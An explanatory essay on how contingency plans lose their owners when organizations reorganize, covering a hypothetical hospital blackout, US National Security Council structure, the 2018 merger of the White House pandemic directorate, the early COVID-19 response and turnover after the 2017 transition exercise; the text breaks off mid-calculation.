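# How contingency plans lose their owners when governments and organizations reorganize or change hands

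## What it means for a contingency plan to have an owner

A contingency plan is a plan for an event that may never happen. Hospitals keep them for power failures, health ministries for pandemics, and national governments for an attack that destroys the capital. A fallback plan is a contingency plan for when the main plan or safeguard fails. Some companies that build advanced AI publish policies of this kind, describing what they will do if a model becomes too capable for its safeguards.

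A plan owner is a person or office with the duty to keep a contingency plan current and the authority to start it or have it started. Ordinary procedures survive because staff use them every week and notice when they break, but a contingency plan may go unused for ten years. In that time, its authors may change jobs, their office may merge with another, and an election or a new chief executive may bring in leaders who have never heard of the plan. Whether it still works then depends largely on whether it has an owner.

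### A hospital plan after its author has left

Suppose a hospital's facilities manager writes the plan for a long power failure. It lists which wards the generator supplies first and which company delivers fuel, and it authorizes the facilities manager to order an evacuation. Then she takes a job elsewhere, and the hospital abolishes her post and divides her work among other departments. Two years later, a storm cuts the power at night.

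A hospital's contingency plan is still on the shelf with every page in place, but the night supervisor does not know it exists. When an engineer finds it, the fuel company's phone number no longer works, and a new intensive care wing is missing from every list. Under the plan, only the holder of a post that the hospital no longer has may order an evacuation. The supervisor is willing to ask the chief executive, but the switchboard puts through calls only from heads of department.

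The binder could not replace the manager, who had known the plan, had the authority to start it, kept it up to date, and had access to the person who makes the decision.

Swanson, Bowen and colleagues (2010) recommend in *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* that staff know their parts of a plan well enough to act without the document, which may be out of reach for the first few hours of a disruption. They also recommend training new appointees shortly after they start. A plan that only its author can operate fails this standard once she leaves.

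The authority to act in an emergency has to be put in writing beforehand. *Federal Continuity Directive 1* (2020), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency wrote for US departments, requires continuity plans to include succession to office and delegations of authority. According to an interview in HSToday, a homeland security publication, an order of succession is a ranked list of positions that settles who takes over a leader's role, while a delegation gives someone the legal power to do specified things on the leader's behalf.

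Keeping a plan up to date is dull and easy to neglect. US hospitals in the public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid must review their emergency plans at least every two years and run exercises twice a year, according to ASPR TRACIE's *Hospital (and Transplant Program) Requirements* (2021), a federal compilation of the rules. Swanson and colleagues also recommend a review after any significant change and more frequent checks of contact lists. In the example, abolishing the manager's post should itself have triggered a review, but the only person responsible for starting one had just left.

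The hospital rules also contain a good test of ownership. A plan may assign duties to job titles without naming anyone, but ASPR TRACIE then has inspectors ask whoever now holds each title to describe the role. If that person couldn't, the plan would lack an owner even if the document were up to date.

Access to the person in charge matters less in a hospital, where the chief executive may work two floors up, than in a large government, where it can be decisive. An official's access does not always match their place on the organization chart. In 2009 the Obama administration merged the White House staffs for national security and homeland security. The homeland security adviser now reported to the national security adviser but kept "direct and immediate access" to the president, according to a congressional research report quoted by Inside Defense.

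### Who might own a plan in the US government

Political appointees and career officials run the American executive branch. The appointees, who include cabinet secretaries and several layers of officials below them, get their jobs from the president and normally leave when the president does. Career officials, including civil servants, diplomats and military officers, stay when the president changes. A new administration therefore replaces most of the people with authority to start a plan but keeps most of those who know what is in it, and the new appointees can learn about the plan from them if the two groups talk.

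They meet on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which Congress created in 1947 to bring diplomatic, military and other advice together before the president decides. The NSC staff coordinate federal departments for the president and work in directorates, each of which covers a region or a subject under a senior director. Many of them are detailees, career officials whom their home agencies lend to the White House for one or two years. In *The Purge*, Curlee (2026) estimates that it takes 12 to 18 months to acquire the working knowledge the job needs. Curlee ran the intelligence directorate until the White House removed her in April 2025, so she is not a neutral source on the removals. But by her figures, even in quiet times, someone on a one-year tour leaves at about the time she has learned the job.

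A directorate cannot start a government-wide plan alone. Its proposals must pass through a policy coordination committee, a committee of deputies, and a committee of cabinet-level principals before they reach the president. The White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), a memorandum that President Trump signed on the first day of his second term, lets any voting member of the council propose an agenda item. The national security adviser decides whether to include it, so a seat on the council does not guarantee that a member can get a subject onto the agenda.

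### Statutes, orders and directives

Plans and the offices that hold them rest on legal instruments, some stronger than others. A statute is a law passed by Congress, and a president cannot repeal it without Congress. An executive order is a formal written instruction from the president. It has legal force only if it draws on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated, and a later president can generally revoke it (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). A presidential directive is an instruction to the executive branch under another title, often "memorandum".

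The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) concludes that a directive can have the same legal force as an executive order, because that force depends on the substance of the instruction rather than its heading. Both stay in force after a change of administration until a president acts, unless their own text sets an end. However, the law requires the government to publish many executive orders in the *Federal Register*, while a directive under another name may never appear there, and a new official is unlikely to take over an instruction she doesn't know exists.

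A policy set by executive order is fragile because a new president can reverse it within weeks of inauguration. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes a policy that was reversed this way three times. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that the law did not oblige them to join a union. Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's decision in February 2001, and Obama reversed Bush's in January 2009.

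President Trump's January 2025 memorandum on the National Security Council shows that a statute binds a president more tightly than a predecessor's directive does. The memorandum revokes President Biden's 2021 directive on the council's organization. But its list of members includes the director of the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, a post first filled under Biden, because the National Security Act makes that director a member. Trump could add members by memorandum, but he would have needed Congress to remove this one.

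An order's legal force does not guarantee that the work gets done. In his first week in office, Obama signed an order that his administration presented as the first step in closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, but the Congressional Research Service noted in 2024 that the facility remained open. An order also cannot authorize spending money that Congress has not appropriated.

### How plans lose their owners

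The most obvious way for a plan to lose its owner is for someone to abolish the responsible office or merge it into another. A merger doesn't always leave the plan without an owner, since the duty can move along with the files. Evidence of such a handover would be a document that assigns the plan to a particular post in the new structure, and a person in that post who knows about it. President Trump's 2025 memorandum has a roughly similar clause for committees, under which those set up by Biden's directive could continue until the national security adviser renewed or ended them. If nobody can produce evidence of a handover, the plan has probably lost its owner, though the same people may have continued the same work under a new title. The dispute over the White House pandemic directorate, which the first Trump administration merged into another directorate in 2018, centers on that possibility.

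In other cases the office stays but its people leave. An organization chart is useless as evidence here because it doesn't change. Departure and arrival dates are better, because they show whether the outgoing and incoming holders overlapped, and handover notes and training records are better still. By Curlee's account, the White House told 160 detailees on January 22, 2025 to clear their desks. Departments then could not identify or reach their counterparts there, and for days or weeks some new appointees could not get into intelligence files they needed because the officers who could have arranged access had gone. She contrasts this with 2021, when most of the career staff stayed for weeks or months, and with 2017, when Trump kept about 50 officials from the Obama years. Her account describes lost contacts and routines, but it does not by itself establish that any particular contingency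 plan disappeared. Establishing that would take a named plan and a successor who had never seen it.

A plan can also lapse because new leaders never re-adopt it. Re-adoption means formally taking over, revising or replacing an inherited plan. This loss is the hardest to prove, because the evidence consists of things that did not happen: no revision since the inauguration, no exercise, no budget request that mentions the plan, no official who recalls reading it. The loss can also be hard to see because the plan still has legal force. Under the Justice Department's opinion, an old directive remains in force until a president acts, so a plan may bind the whole executive branch while nobody in office regards it as theirs. It is also easy to mistake a replaced plan for a lapsed one. If the new team read the plan, disliked it and wrote another, a dated successor document would show that they replaced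 it.

Finally, an office can exist in law or on an organization chart without staff, money or access. Budgets and headcounts quickly show whether it has money and staff, and meeting records would show whether its head ever met anyone with the power to make decisions. The Institute for Global Affairs' *Who's Who on Trump's National Security Council?*, from about May 2025, reports that the president had appointed nobody to the council's directorates for Africa and for global health. Statutes offer little protection against this. Curlee points out that Congress capped the council's professional staff at 200 in a defense law for fiscal year 2017 but never set a minimum.

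These losses often happen together, since a merger can prompt resignations, and resignations can leave nobody to present a plan to the new leaders. Dates help to separate them. If the last person who understood a plan resigned a year before the merger, the merger should not be blamed for that loss.

### Why reorganize at all

Governments sometimes have good reason to merge offices, because a merger may give a plan its first real owner. When two offices each hold half of a plan, neither can start it. The United States has had two councils with overlapping subjects, one for national security and one for homeland security. Presidents of both parties have favored a single staff for the two councils. Obama joined their staffs in 2009, and Trump's 2025 memorandum also provides for a single staff.

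Large coordinating staffs are also slow, and a plan with a diligent owner is not much use if the decision to start it takes weeks of committee meetings. By Curlee's count, the council's policy staff numbered about 100 under Clinton and peaked at 222 under Obama. Robert Gates and Leon Panetta, both defense secretaries under Obama, complained that the White House micromanaged their department and held repetitive meetings. Critics of Biden's council, which ended with a staff of 186, called its decisions slow and cumbersome. Congress set its cap of 200 because it was concerned that the staff had grown too big.

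Some contingency plans should be thrown out. A plan that relies on outdated technology or an agency that no longer exists can waste the first hours of an emergency. Leaders who replace it with a better one are doing the upkeep their predecessors neglected.

There is also a democratic argument for letting a new government replace contingency plans. The plans contain policy choices, such as whom to protect first, what to close, and how much to spend on an event that may never come, and voters who change their government may want different choices. In the 2025 memorandum, the White House argued that threats change quickly and cross departmental lines, so the government's structures must adapt to match. But the right to replace a plan does not require leaving a dangerous interval in which there is no plan.

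### Blaming the reorganization

When something goes wrong after an office closes, people readily suspect the closure. AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats, argued that several missteps of early 2026 "could all have been avoided" with a rigorous process at the NSC. These included a sudden shutdown of airspace over El Paso and the scramble of Americans to leave the Middle East after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Curlee likewise blames the dismissals for the failure to plan for Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for oil shipments.

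They may be right, but the order of events does not show it, and two facts in Curlee's own article weaken her argument. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, had warned the president before the strikes that Iran could be expected to close the strait, so the warning reached him without the old staff. And the George W. Bush administration, with about 204 people on the council's policy staff, went into Iraq without a workable plan for what would follow. Curlee attributes that failure to powerful officials who bypassed the process, so a full staff does not guarantee a workable plan. The cuts and the bad decision may also have a common cause, since a president who wants little advice will cut the number of advisers and ignore the ones who remain.

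Her point about evacuation is stronger because it is narrower and concerns a definite step that someone had to take by a certain time. The government launched the strikes without placing charter flights in the region, and the State Department did not urge Americans to leave until two days later, when airspace across the region had closed. She would still need to show that the dismissed officials were responsible for that step and that the president would have agreed to it even though it would have warned Iran. Researchers can sometimes measure the average effect of turnover by comparing many offices, but that average can't establish what turnover did in a single case.

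The lack of an owner explains some failures at the hospital but not others. If floodwater disables the generator, the patients have to leave whether or not the facilities manager still works there. But if the generator runs out of fuel because the only telephone number in the binder no longer works, her departure and the hospital's failure to replace her contributed greatly to the problem.

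## The White House pandemic directorate and its merger in 2018

In May 2018 the Trump White House broke up the Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense (the "pandemic directorate"), a small National Security Council (NSC) team responsible for preparing the government for epidemics and biological attacks. Twenty months later a new coronavirus reached the United States, and people who had built the directorate blamed its closure for part of the slow response. The officials who had reorganized the NSC denied that they had closed the directorate.

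### The office from 1998 to 2017

The White House had opened and closed such an office twice before. Kenneth Bernard, a physician and rear admiral in the Public Health Service, ran the first one on President Clinton's NSC staff from 1998. By his account in TIME, George W. Bush's incoming administration ignored him and abolished his post. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, Bernard returned in November 2002 as Bush's special assistant for biodefense. His new office belonged to the Homeland Security Council, whose staff Obama later merged with the NSC's.

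The second closure came in Obama's first year. PJ Media's *FLASHBACK* (2020), a conservative site's response to the outrage over Trump's decision, quotes a Washington Post report that Obama eliminated the White House Health and Security Office in 2009. According to Government Executive's *Ebola Returns Just as the White House Loses Its Top Biodefense Expert*, the new administration at first split the work on epidemics and biological threats between two teams, one for resilience and one for weapons of mass destruction. Trump's NSC returned to a similar arrangement nine years later, so the Ebola epidemic of 2014 is a rough test of how the White House handles an outbreak without a dedicated directorate.

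The National Security Council (NSC) staff at first coped badly with the 2014 Ebola outbreak. In Just Security's *Lessons Ignored*, Jeremy Konyndyk, who led foreign disaster assistance at the US Agency for International Development under Obama, writes that several parts of the NSC staff each dealt with their own federal departments, and none could see the whole response. Gaps in the policy on screening travelers from West Africa led several governors to impose their own quarantines on returning medical workers. In October, Obama appointed Ron Klain as "Ebola czar". Under Klain, the government sent all travelers from the affected countries through five airports, screened them there and put them in touch with local health departments for 21 days of monitoring. This required cooperation between the aviation regulator, the border agency, two cabinet departments, the Centers for Disease Control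 and Prevention (CDC) and the states. Konyndyk argues that only the White House can settle a problem spread over so many agencies.

The delay had causes besides the NSC's structure. In *Health Security Downgraded at the White House*, Stephen Morrison, who directs global health policy at the think tank CSIS, also blames the Obama administration for taking months to recognize how badly the World Health Organization was failing.

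The directorate grew out of Klain's advice to keep a permanent position at the NSC, and its founding date depends on which step is counted. Columbia Law School's *NSC Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense Dissolved* gives 2014, the year of Klain's appointment. Majalla describes the directorate as part of a post-Ebola strategy that began with a program Congress funded in December 2014, which may explain the early date. 6abc's *American Catastrophe* traces the office to Klain's suggestion in 2015, and TIME credits Susan Rice, then national security adviser, with making it permanent that year. Stephen Morrison puts its creation in the fall of 2016, when it got its first senior director, Beth Cameron, a biologist who took the post in September. This date matters most for ownership of the plans, because nobody held the post before then.

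The directorate was about four months old when Trump took office. TIME attributes its survival to Tom Bossert, Trump's homeland security adviser, who recommended keeping it. Cameron stayed until March 2017. Her successor was Timothy Ziemer, a retired rear admiral who had run the President's Malaria Initiative under Bush and Obama. The closures of 2001 and 2009 had followed a change of president, but the 2018 merger followed only a change of national security adviser.

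### April to July 2018

Ziemer reported to two people, Bossert and the national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, and he lost both within weeks. Trump chose John Bolton in March to replace McMaster. Bolton took over in April with plans to streamline the NSC, and Bossert, who had argued for keeping the directorate, left the next day. Government Executive reported that Bossert had resigned. Snopes' *Did Trump Fire the US Pandemic Response Team?* describes a firing, and Stephen Morrison wrote that Bolton had dismissed him to consolidate power.

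The White House also downgraded Bossert's old post of homeland security adviser, whose holder could no longer convene the cabinet, according to Vanity Fair's *How Trump Gutted Obama’s Pandemic-Preparedness Systems* (2020). If that is right, it may have mattered more than anything that happened to the directorate, because an adviser who can convene cabinet secretaries can settle disputes between their departments and a senior director cannot. The magazine describes how the two posts worked together during an outbreak in Cameron's time. Her team wrote a memo for Rice and for Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, and the matter then went to the president and the departments.

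Ziemer's last day was Tuesday, May 8, the day Congo declared a new Ebola outbreak, according to The Independent's *Top White House official in charge of pandemic response exits* (2018). Stephen Morrison dates the dismissal to May 9, when the news became public. Nobody replaced Ziemer. The NSC's spokesman said he had left "on the warmest terms", while a person familiar with the reorganization said he had fought to keep his team together and failed.

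Two members of the team moved to the unit for weapons of mass destruction, and a third official's position went to the unit for international organizations. Andrea Hall, the senior director for weapons of mass destruction and biodefense, took over Ziemer's most pressing task, an overdue national biodefense strategy that Congress had demanded. She knew it well because she had worked beside Ziemer in the next office. She also began supervising Luciana Borio, an infectious disease specialist who had led epidemic responses at the Food and Drug Administration. That same week, Borio had told a symposium on the 1918 influenza that she feared the country was not ready for another flu pandemic.

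On May 18, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Patty Murray wrote to Bolton asking him to name the top White House official for global health security and describe that person's public health experience (United States Senate, 2018). They had seen reports that Hall and Borio were leading the NSC's response to Ebola. The question was fair because Hall, though her colleagues outside government thought highly of her, had spent the 13 years before she joined the NSC working on nuclear proliferation and weapons of mass destruction.

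By July 2018, Hall's unit had become part of a larger directorate. Tim Morrison (2020), in *No, the White House didn’t ‘dissolve’ its pandemic response office*, describes a new counterproliferation and biodefense directorate that combined three older ones, which had covered arms control and nonproliferation, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and global health and biodefense. Morrison led it for a year from that July, and his successor still held the post in March 2020.

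### Who took over the work

Cameron told TIME that the directorate was meant to act as a smoke alarm. Its staff looked for the first sign of an outbreak and took expert advice straight to decision-makers. They also strengthened international disease surveillance and measured whether other countries had the laboratories, emergency centers and epidemiologists to stop an outbreak early. KFF's *Trump Administration Faces COVID-19 Pandemic Without NSC Global Health Security Team* summarizes a Los Angeles Times report that in early 2017 the staff tracked the H7N9 influenza virus daily and coordinated health agencies, the State Department and the Pentagon in case it reached the United States.

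Most of this work had a recognizable new home after the merger.

| Task | Before May 2018 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Watching outbreaks and warning senior officials | The directorate's staff under Ziemer | Specialists under Hall, then Tim Morrison, who also dealt with weapons |
| Finishing the national biodefense strategy | Ziemer | Hall, then Tim Morrison's directorate, which completed it in 2018 |
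| White House work on Ebola in Congo | Ziemer, until the day of the outbreak | Hall and Borio, then Tim Morrison's directorate |
| Day-to-day coordination of departments in a biological emergency | The directorate | The secretary of health and human services, under the 2018 strategy |
| Pressing for pandemic readiness as a senior official's only job | Ziemer | Nobody |

The handover of the biodefense strategy was real, since Hall had been involved in the strategy from the start. On paper, the 2018 strategy also moved responsibility for coordination to the secretary of health and human services.

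But the new owner had the duty without all the authority it required, because a cabinet secretary has little power over other departments. Alex Azar, the health secretary when the coronavirus arrived, told Senate investigators that "no Cabinet secretary can command the efforts of peer Cabinet colleagues". Kevin Yeskey, a senior official in Azar's department, added that it had little experience of coordinating other agencies. Both accounts appear in *Historically Unprepared* (2022), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

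The main loss, shown in the last row of the table, was a senior White House official who worked only on pandemic preparedness. Nobody had that role after May 2018.

### "Dissolved" or "streamlined"

Much of the public argument in March 2020 was about whether the directorate had been "closed" or "merged". Both sides accept that it ceased to exist as a separate office, that Ziemer left without a successor, and that biological experts stayed in the White House. Cameron said so in the Washington Post article that accused Trump of closing her office. An administration official had said something close to the critics' view in May 2018, telling The Independent, "We lost a little bit of the leadership, but the expertise remains."

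Lucas (2020) reports in *The Truth About the Charge That Trump ‘Eliminated’ White House Pandemic Office* that Tim Morrison claimed no staff member lost their position. This is true only if one excludes Ziemer. Lucas also quotes the Washington Post's fact-checkers, who found neither story "entirely incorrect".

The real disagreement is over whether pandemic readiness needs a senior official of its own. Tim Morrison thought the combined directorate was stronger, because people working on related threats could share what they knew and because the merger removed layers from the reporting chain. He also thought the whole NSC needed cutting. He cited a Post article that had its staff growing fourfold between Clinton and Obama's second term, to nearly 400. (Curlee's lower count covers policy staff only.)

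Thomas Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Hall but worried about the demands on her time, because she would now also have to think about North Korea and Iran. Klain predicted that epidemics would always get lower priority than weapons, and that the team's attention would gradually shift from natural disease, which is more common, to deliberate attacks. Bernard thought the change signaled to every department that the president and Bolton did not value the work.

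Konyndyk goes further and says that the reorganization left specialists with little ability to reach decision-makers, which is only partly right. The specialists in the merged directorate still had a senior director above them, and Tim Morrison's title was no lower than Ziemer's. But they had lost a senior director who could use all of his limited time with the national security adviser to discuss their subject. That loss mattered more when other subjects were pressing, and in 2018 and 2019 the White House was very busy with nuclear issues in North Korea and Iran.

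In Tim Morrison's favor, his team produced the biodefense strategy and a presidential memorandum to carry it out, drafted an executive order on modernizing influenza vaccines, and coordinated the American response to Ebola in Congo. Producing these three documents in so short a time suggests that the subject was not neglected.

The Ebola response is weaker evidence. Tim Morrison himself told TIME that the United States had a vaccine and a Congolese government that wanted to cooperate. Konyndyk adds that the outbreak posed no real threat inside the United States and that several groups of health experts criticized the American response at the time. The response also tested only the merged team's work abroad, not its ability to prepare American hospitals and laboratories or get federal agencies to act together at home.

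Nearly everyone in this dispute was defending their own decisions. Cameron and Klain had created the directorate, and Bolton and Tim Morrison had merged it, so statements from before the pandemic are more valuable. In November 2019, a CSIS commission that included Republican and Democratic members of Congress published *Ending the Cycle of Crisis and Complacency in U.S. Global Health Security*. Its first recommendation was to restore health security leadership at the NSC. The commissioners did not know that a pandemic was weeks away, so they were not looking for someone to blame, although Stephen Morrison's own institution, CSIS, had convened them.

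Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's infectious disease institute and had worked with the directorate, told Congress in March 2020 that it would be nice if the office were still there, but he declined to call its elimination a mistake, iNFOnews reported. Two days later, a reporter asked Trump about the closure, and he said he didn't know anything about it. Biden restored the directorate by executive order on his first day in office (Jacobson, 2021, *Biden restores White House office for global health security*), and Cameron returned to lead it.

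### What a separate directorate could have changed in early 2020

Cameron wrote in March 2020 that closing the office had contributed to a "sluggish domestic response", according to NTI, the nonprofit where she then worked. James Carafano of the conservative Heritage Foundation told Lucas that the NSC would have had only a minor role anyway. Readers can check both claims against the Senate investigators' chronology, which is especially useful where it favors the Trump administration because the investigators were otherwise harshly critical of the administration.

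CDC learned of the outbreak on December 30, 2019, from a public report. On January 3 Azar told his department to notify the NSC. From January 14 the NSC staff ran daily meetings of assistant-secretary-level officials. Matthew Pottinger, the deputy national security adviser, had authorized the meetings in order to press CDC, the intelligence agencies and foreign partners for information. The following week he began chairing meetings of deputy cabinet secretaries. CDC confirmed the first American case on January 21. Later that month, Chinese scientists told Pottinger that the virus was spreading out of control and that roughly half of cases involved spread without symptoms. They said he should compare it to the 1918 flu pandemic rather than the 2003 SARS outbreak. The president heard this immediately.

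Cameron's claim that there was no clear White House-led structure when the virus emerged is therefore too strong, because one existed for two weeks. Kyle McGowan, then CDC's chief of staff, told the investigators that everyone knew how an NSC process worked and that career specialists could argue over a problem before their recommendation went up to the cabinet. He thought this forum disappeared after January 29, when the White House announced a coronavirus task force chaired by Azar, and that daily calls became a way to hand down decisions. Pottinger defended the change because he wanted someone above an assistant secretary to coordinate the response. The White House made that choice in January 2020, and it does not follow from the 2018 merger.

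Carafano's view is also hard to reconcile with the events of these two weeks. The NSC staff convened the departments every day, and its specialists on weapons of mass destruction and resilience had reviewed the pandemic plan the departments intended to use.

#### An earlier start

Eleven days passed between Azar's instruction and the first daily meeting. Cameron told TIME that her team would have been "sending up flares" long before the first American case. The directorate had followed H7N9 closely in 2017, so it is reasonable to think it would have called the departments together sooner.

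The gain from extra days in January might have been small. Officials were using the first meetings to find out what was happening in Wuhan, and more meetings could not have made China release the information it was withholding. The government might also have failed to use the extra time. It lost most of February, when urgent jobs such as bringing Americans home crowded out planning for tests and protective equipment.

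#### Testing

The failure of the first tests is the best support for Cameron's argument. CDC's test kits did not work properly, which delayed testing by at least three weeks. Until February 27, the agency also limited tests mostly to people who had been to China or near a confirmed case, although data from early February already showed that most cases outside China involved no travel there. By the end of February, it had tested fewer than 1,200 people.

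No White House directorate could have found the fault in CDC's laboratory, but commercial laboratories offered a way around it. The White House task force brought them in during early March, and by April they were doing more than 80 percent of the country's tests. Cameron said her team would have asked whether there were other options without waiting to understand what had gone wrong. If a senior official had asked this in the second week of February and got FDA to clear the regulatory obstacles, the country might have had useful numbers of tests two or three weeks earlier.

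The second of those two conditions is the harder one. Tim Morrison said in March 2020 that the people he had hired were working 18 hours a day. If they raised the same question in February and nobody acted, a separate directorate might have done no better. If they never raised it because weapons work or travel restrictions had taken up their time, Cameron is right about the merger. Their emails from those weeks would help more than an organization chart to settle which of these happened.

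#### Quarrels between agencies

From the beginning, the CDC and the office of the assistant secretary for preparedness and response, both in Azar's department, disagreed about who was in charge. Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary, told the investigators that he almost "came to blows" with a senior CDC official over the passengers of the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship with infected Americans aboard. Hospitals called the government to ask which office was leading and got no clear answer.

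The confusion over roles predated the merger. Government auditors had asked for clearer roles in public health emergencies for more than a decade, including the twenty months when the directorate existed, and an exercise in 2019 exposed the confusion again. A full-time senior director might still have forced a decision in particular cases, much as Klain did with the airports in 2014. But the president had just appointed Klain as czar to take charge. Ziemer could not protect his own team from Bolton, and an official in his position would probably not have had much more success with two feuding agencies.

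#### Masks and money

In 2020 the federal stockpile held 12.5 million N95 respirators, many expired. CDC had estimated years earlier that health workers would need at least 1.7 to 3.5 billion in a pandemic. The stockpile had never replaced what it sent out during the 2009 influenza pandemic because it lacked the funds. No office could have fixed the shortage in a month.

Some smaller decisions were still open. In early February, the State Department flew 17.8 tons of donated protective equipment to China, and Health Secretary Alex Azar told the White House budget office that the government would need a large sum in emergency funding. The administration did not ask Congress for it until February 24. The government awarded its first large contracts for protective equipment on March 21, and deliveries did not start until May. A senior director with an office in the White House complex would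 have been well placed to object to the flights and press for the budget request. Earlier contracts would have helped hospitals later in the spring, though probably not in March, because manufacturers were also short of materials.

#### The move to nationwide restrictions

The largest delay was in moving from keeping the virus out to slowing its spread at home. The administration announced its first nationwide measures on March 16, 55 days after the first confirmed case. In Cheddar's *Former White House Pandemic Official Calls for Unified Response to Reopening*, Cameron says that the country would have been better prepared with a senior, practiced White House team focused only on pandemics.

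A pandemic director might have brought the March measures forward, but would have had to change Trump's mind after Pottinger, the deputy national security adviser, had failed to. Pottinger's news from the Chinese scientists had reached Trump before February 9, when a senior official at the Department of Veterans Affairs told other senior officials that the United States was only a couple of weeks behind China. A former administration official told TIME that Trump hated to admit anything that might hurt the economy and avoided saying anything about Xi Jinping that might endanger a trade deal.

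## The January 2017 transition exercise and the officials who left

A week before President Trump's first inauguration, thirty members of his incoming team spent an afternoon rehearsing national emergencies, including a pandemic, with the officials they were about to replace. Most of the thirty no longer worked for him when COVID-19 reached the United States three years later. Their departure is another possible explanation for the slow response in 2020, separate from the merger of the pandemic directorate.

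### The law and the afternoon of January 13

In a transition exercise, outgoing and incoming officials rehearse an emergency together before an inauguration. George W. Bush's White House held one for Obama's team on January 13, 2009, at the end of a series of briefings. Bush's spokesman, quoted in Inside Defense, noted that this was the first change of president since the September 11 attacks and the creation of the Department of Homeland Security.

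Bush's staff did this before Congress required it. In 2010 Congress authorized presidents to set up a council of senior officials to coordinate a transition, but did not require them to. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs argued in *Presidential Transitions Improvements Act of 2015* (2015) that the council should be mandatory because the weeks between an election and an inauguration were too short for a new team to prepare. The resulting law, the Edward "Ted" Kaufman and Michael Leavitt Presidential Transitions Improvements Act of 2015, took effect in March 2016. It requires the president to set up the council at least six months before an election, and requires the council to "prepare and host interagency emergency preparedness and response exercises".

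The law does not specify who must attend, how long an exercise lasts, which emergency it covers or what anyone should do afterwards. It lets the government train appointees who arrive partway through a president's term, but it does not require the White House to repeat the exercise for them.

Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, chaired the 2017 exercise. She asked Tom Bossert, who was about to succeed her, to run it with her, according to a press account excerpted by WestExec, the consulting firm she later joined. Monaco and Gupta (2018) call the exercise "daylong", but a later Brookings Institution study puts it at three hours. Three hours is more likely. At a White House briefing that began at 12:50 that day, press secretary Josh Earnest told reporters that the exercise was under way, was not an all-day event and would take up much of the afternoon (*Press Briefing by Press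 Secretary Josh Earnest*, 2017).

The exercise was meant to show incoming officials which powers, policies and coordinating bodies the government already had for a major domestic emergency. Participants spent most of it in one large group, discussing hypothetical events and reviewing real ones that Obama's officials had handled. The White House's *Readout of the Principal-Level Transition Exercise* (2017) lists 41 outgoing and 30 incoming participants. An equal share of three hours would have given each person about two and a half minutes to speak.

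In the pandemic scenario that Monaco (2020) describes in *Pandemic Disease Is a Threat to National Security*, a new virus was spreading fast, transport had stopped, supply chains had broken down and stock prices were falling. Hospitals were struggling, and a vaccine was many months away. The organizers chose a new strain of influenza because it passes easily between people. In WestExec's *Lisa Monaco Interviewed on CNN's Newsroom*, she adds that the scenario raised questions about supply shortages, quarantine and when to close schools.

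Monaco did not invent the pandemic scenario in hindsight, because she and Gupta had already written about it in September 2018. The White House's 2017 readout does not mention a pandemic, but the outgoing participants included the health secretary, the CDC director and Anthony Fauci. Hindsight may still have affected which details Monaco chose to recall in her essay of March 3, 2020, when the scenario's resemblance to the news was obvious.

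### Who was left by 2020

In spring 2020, Kathryn Dunn Tenpas of Brookings found that 8 of the 30 incoming participants still worked for Trump (*How instability and high turnover on the Trump staff hindered the response*, 2020). Those who had left included Bossert, the first national security adviser Michael Flynn, and the first health secretary Tom Price, all of whom would have had central jobs in a pandemic.

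Tenpas then compared this turnover with turnover under Obama and Bush. She counted everyone who had held each of the 11 White House posts at the top of the list of outgoing participants, from Monaco's job to the budget director's, by the same point in each presidency. For Trump, that point was December 2019, when the virus appeared in China.

Her totals include the first holder of each post, whose arrival is not turnover. Trump's total was double Bush's, but subtracting those 11 people from each shows that Trump had more than four times as many replacements.

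| | Trump, to December 2019 | Obama, to December 2011 | Bush, to December 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who held the 11 posts | 32 | 19 | 16 |
| Replacements | 21 | 8 | 5 |
| Replacements in the three top NSC staff posts | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Replacements without the deputy homeland security adviser | 19 | 8 | 4 |

More than half of the replacements under Trump were in three posts: national security adviser, deputy national security adviser and NSC chief of staff. Six people served as deputy national security adviser in less than three years.

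Tenpas had trouble identifying the deputy homeland security advisers, so she assumed that each new adviser brought a new deputy. Leaving that post out, as in the last row of the table, hardly changes the result.

Some replacements, however, had attended the exercise themselves. Trump's first chief of staff, Reince Priebus, attended it, and so did his two successors before the pandemic, John Kelly and Mick Mulvaney, who were then nominees for other jobs. Tenpas counts two replacements in that post, but when the pandemic began it was still held by someone who had attended. On March 6, 2020, during the pandemic, Trump replaced Mulvaney with Mark Meadows, who is not on the list of participants.

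Vacancies have the opposite effect on the count, making offices look more stable than they were. Tenpas points out that the post of director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy was empty for about two years before Trump's director took it. It still looks like the most stable post in his White House, because it had one holder and no replacements.

### The health department and the career staff

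All 11 posts were in the White House, so Tenpas's count leaves out the health department, CDC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, as well as most career officials. The departments were also short of confirmed leaders. Just before Biden's inauguration, Christina Condreay of the Center for Presidential Transition, part of the nonpartisan Partnership for Public Service, examined 50 Senate-confirmed posts in public health and emergency response. Only 28 had a confirmed official in place when the pandemic began, and 20 confirmed officials had resigned by March 1, 2020. At the end of Obama's third year, 49 of the 50 posts were permanently filled.

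Career officials probably remembered more. Fauci took part in the 2017 exercise on the outgoing side and still ran the same institute in 2020. The Partnership for Public Service's *The 2020-21 Presidential Transition* (2022) found that about half of the officials who managed their agencies' transitions in 2020 had also worked on the 2016 transition. Agencies chose many of them for their experience, so this is not a fair measure of how many people stay, but it suggests that counting everyone in government who remembered the exercise would give a higher share than 8 of 30. Still, career officials could not do everything the departed appointees could. Fauci, for example, had no authority to convene the cabinet, though he could advise it.

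### How long a trained team lasts

Tenpas's figure can give a rough idea of how many people an administration would have to train. Eight of 30 is about 27 percent, and about 3.2 years passed between the exercise and her count. If the same fraction *r* of the group stays each year, then

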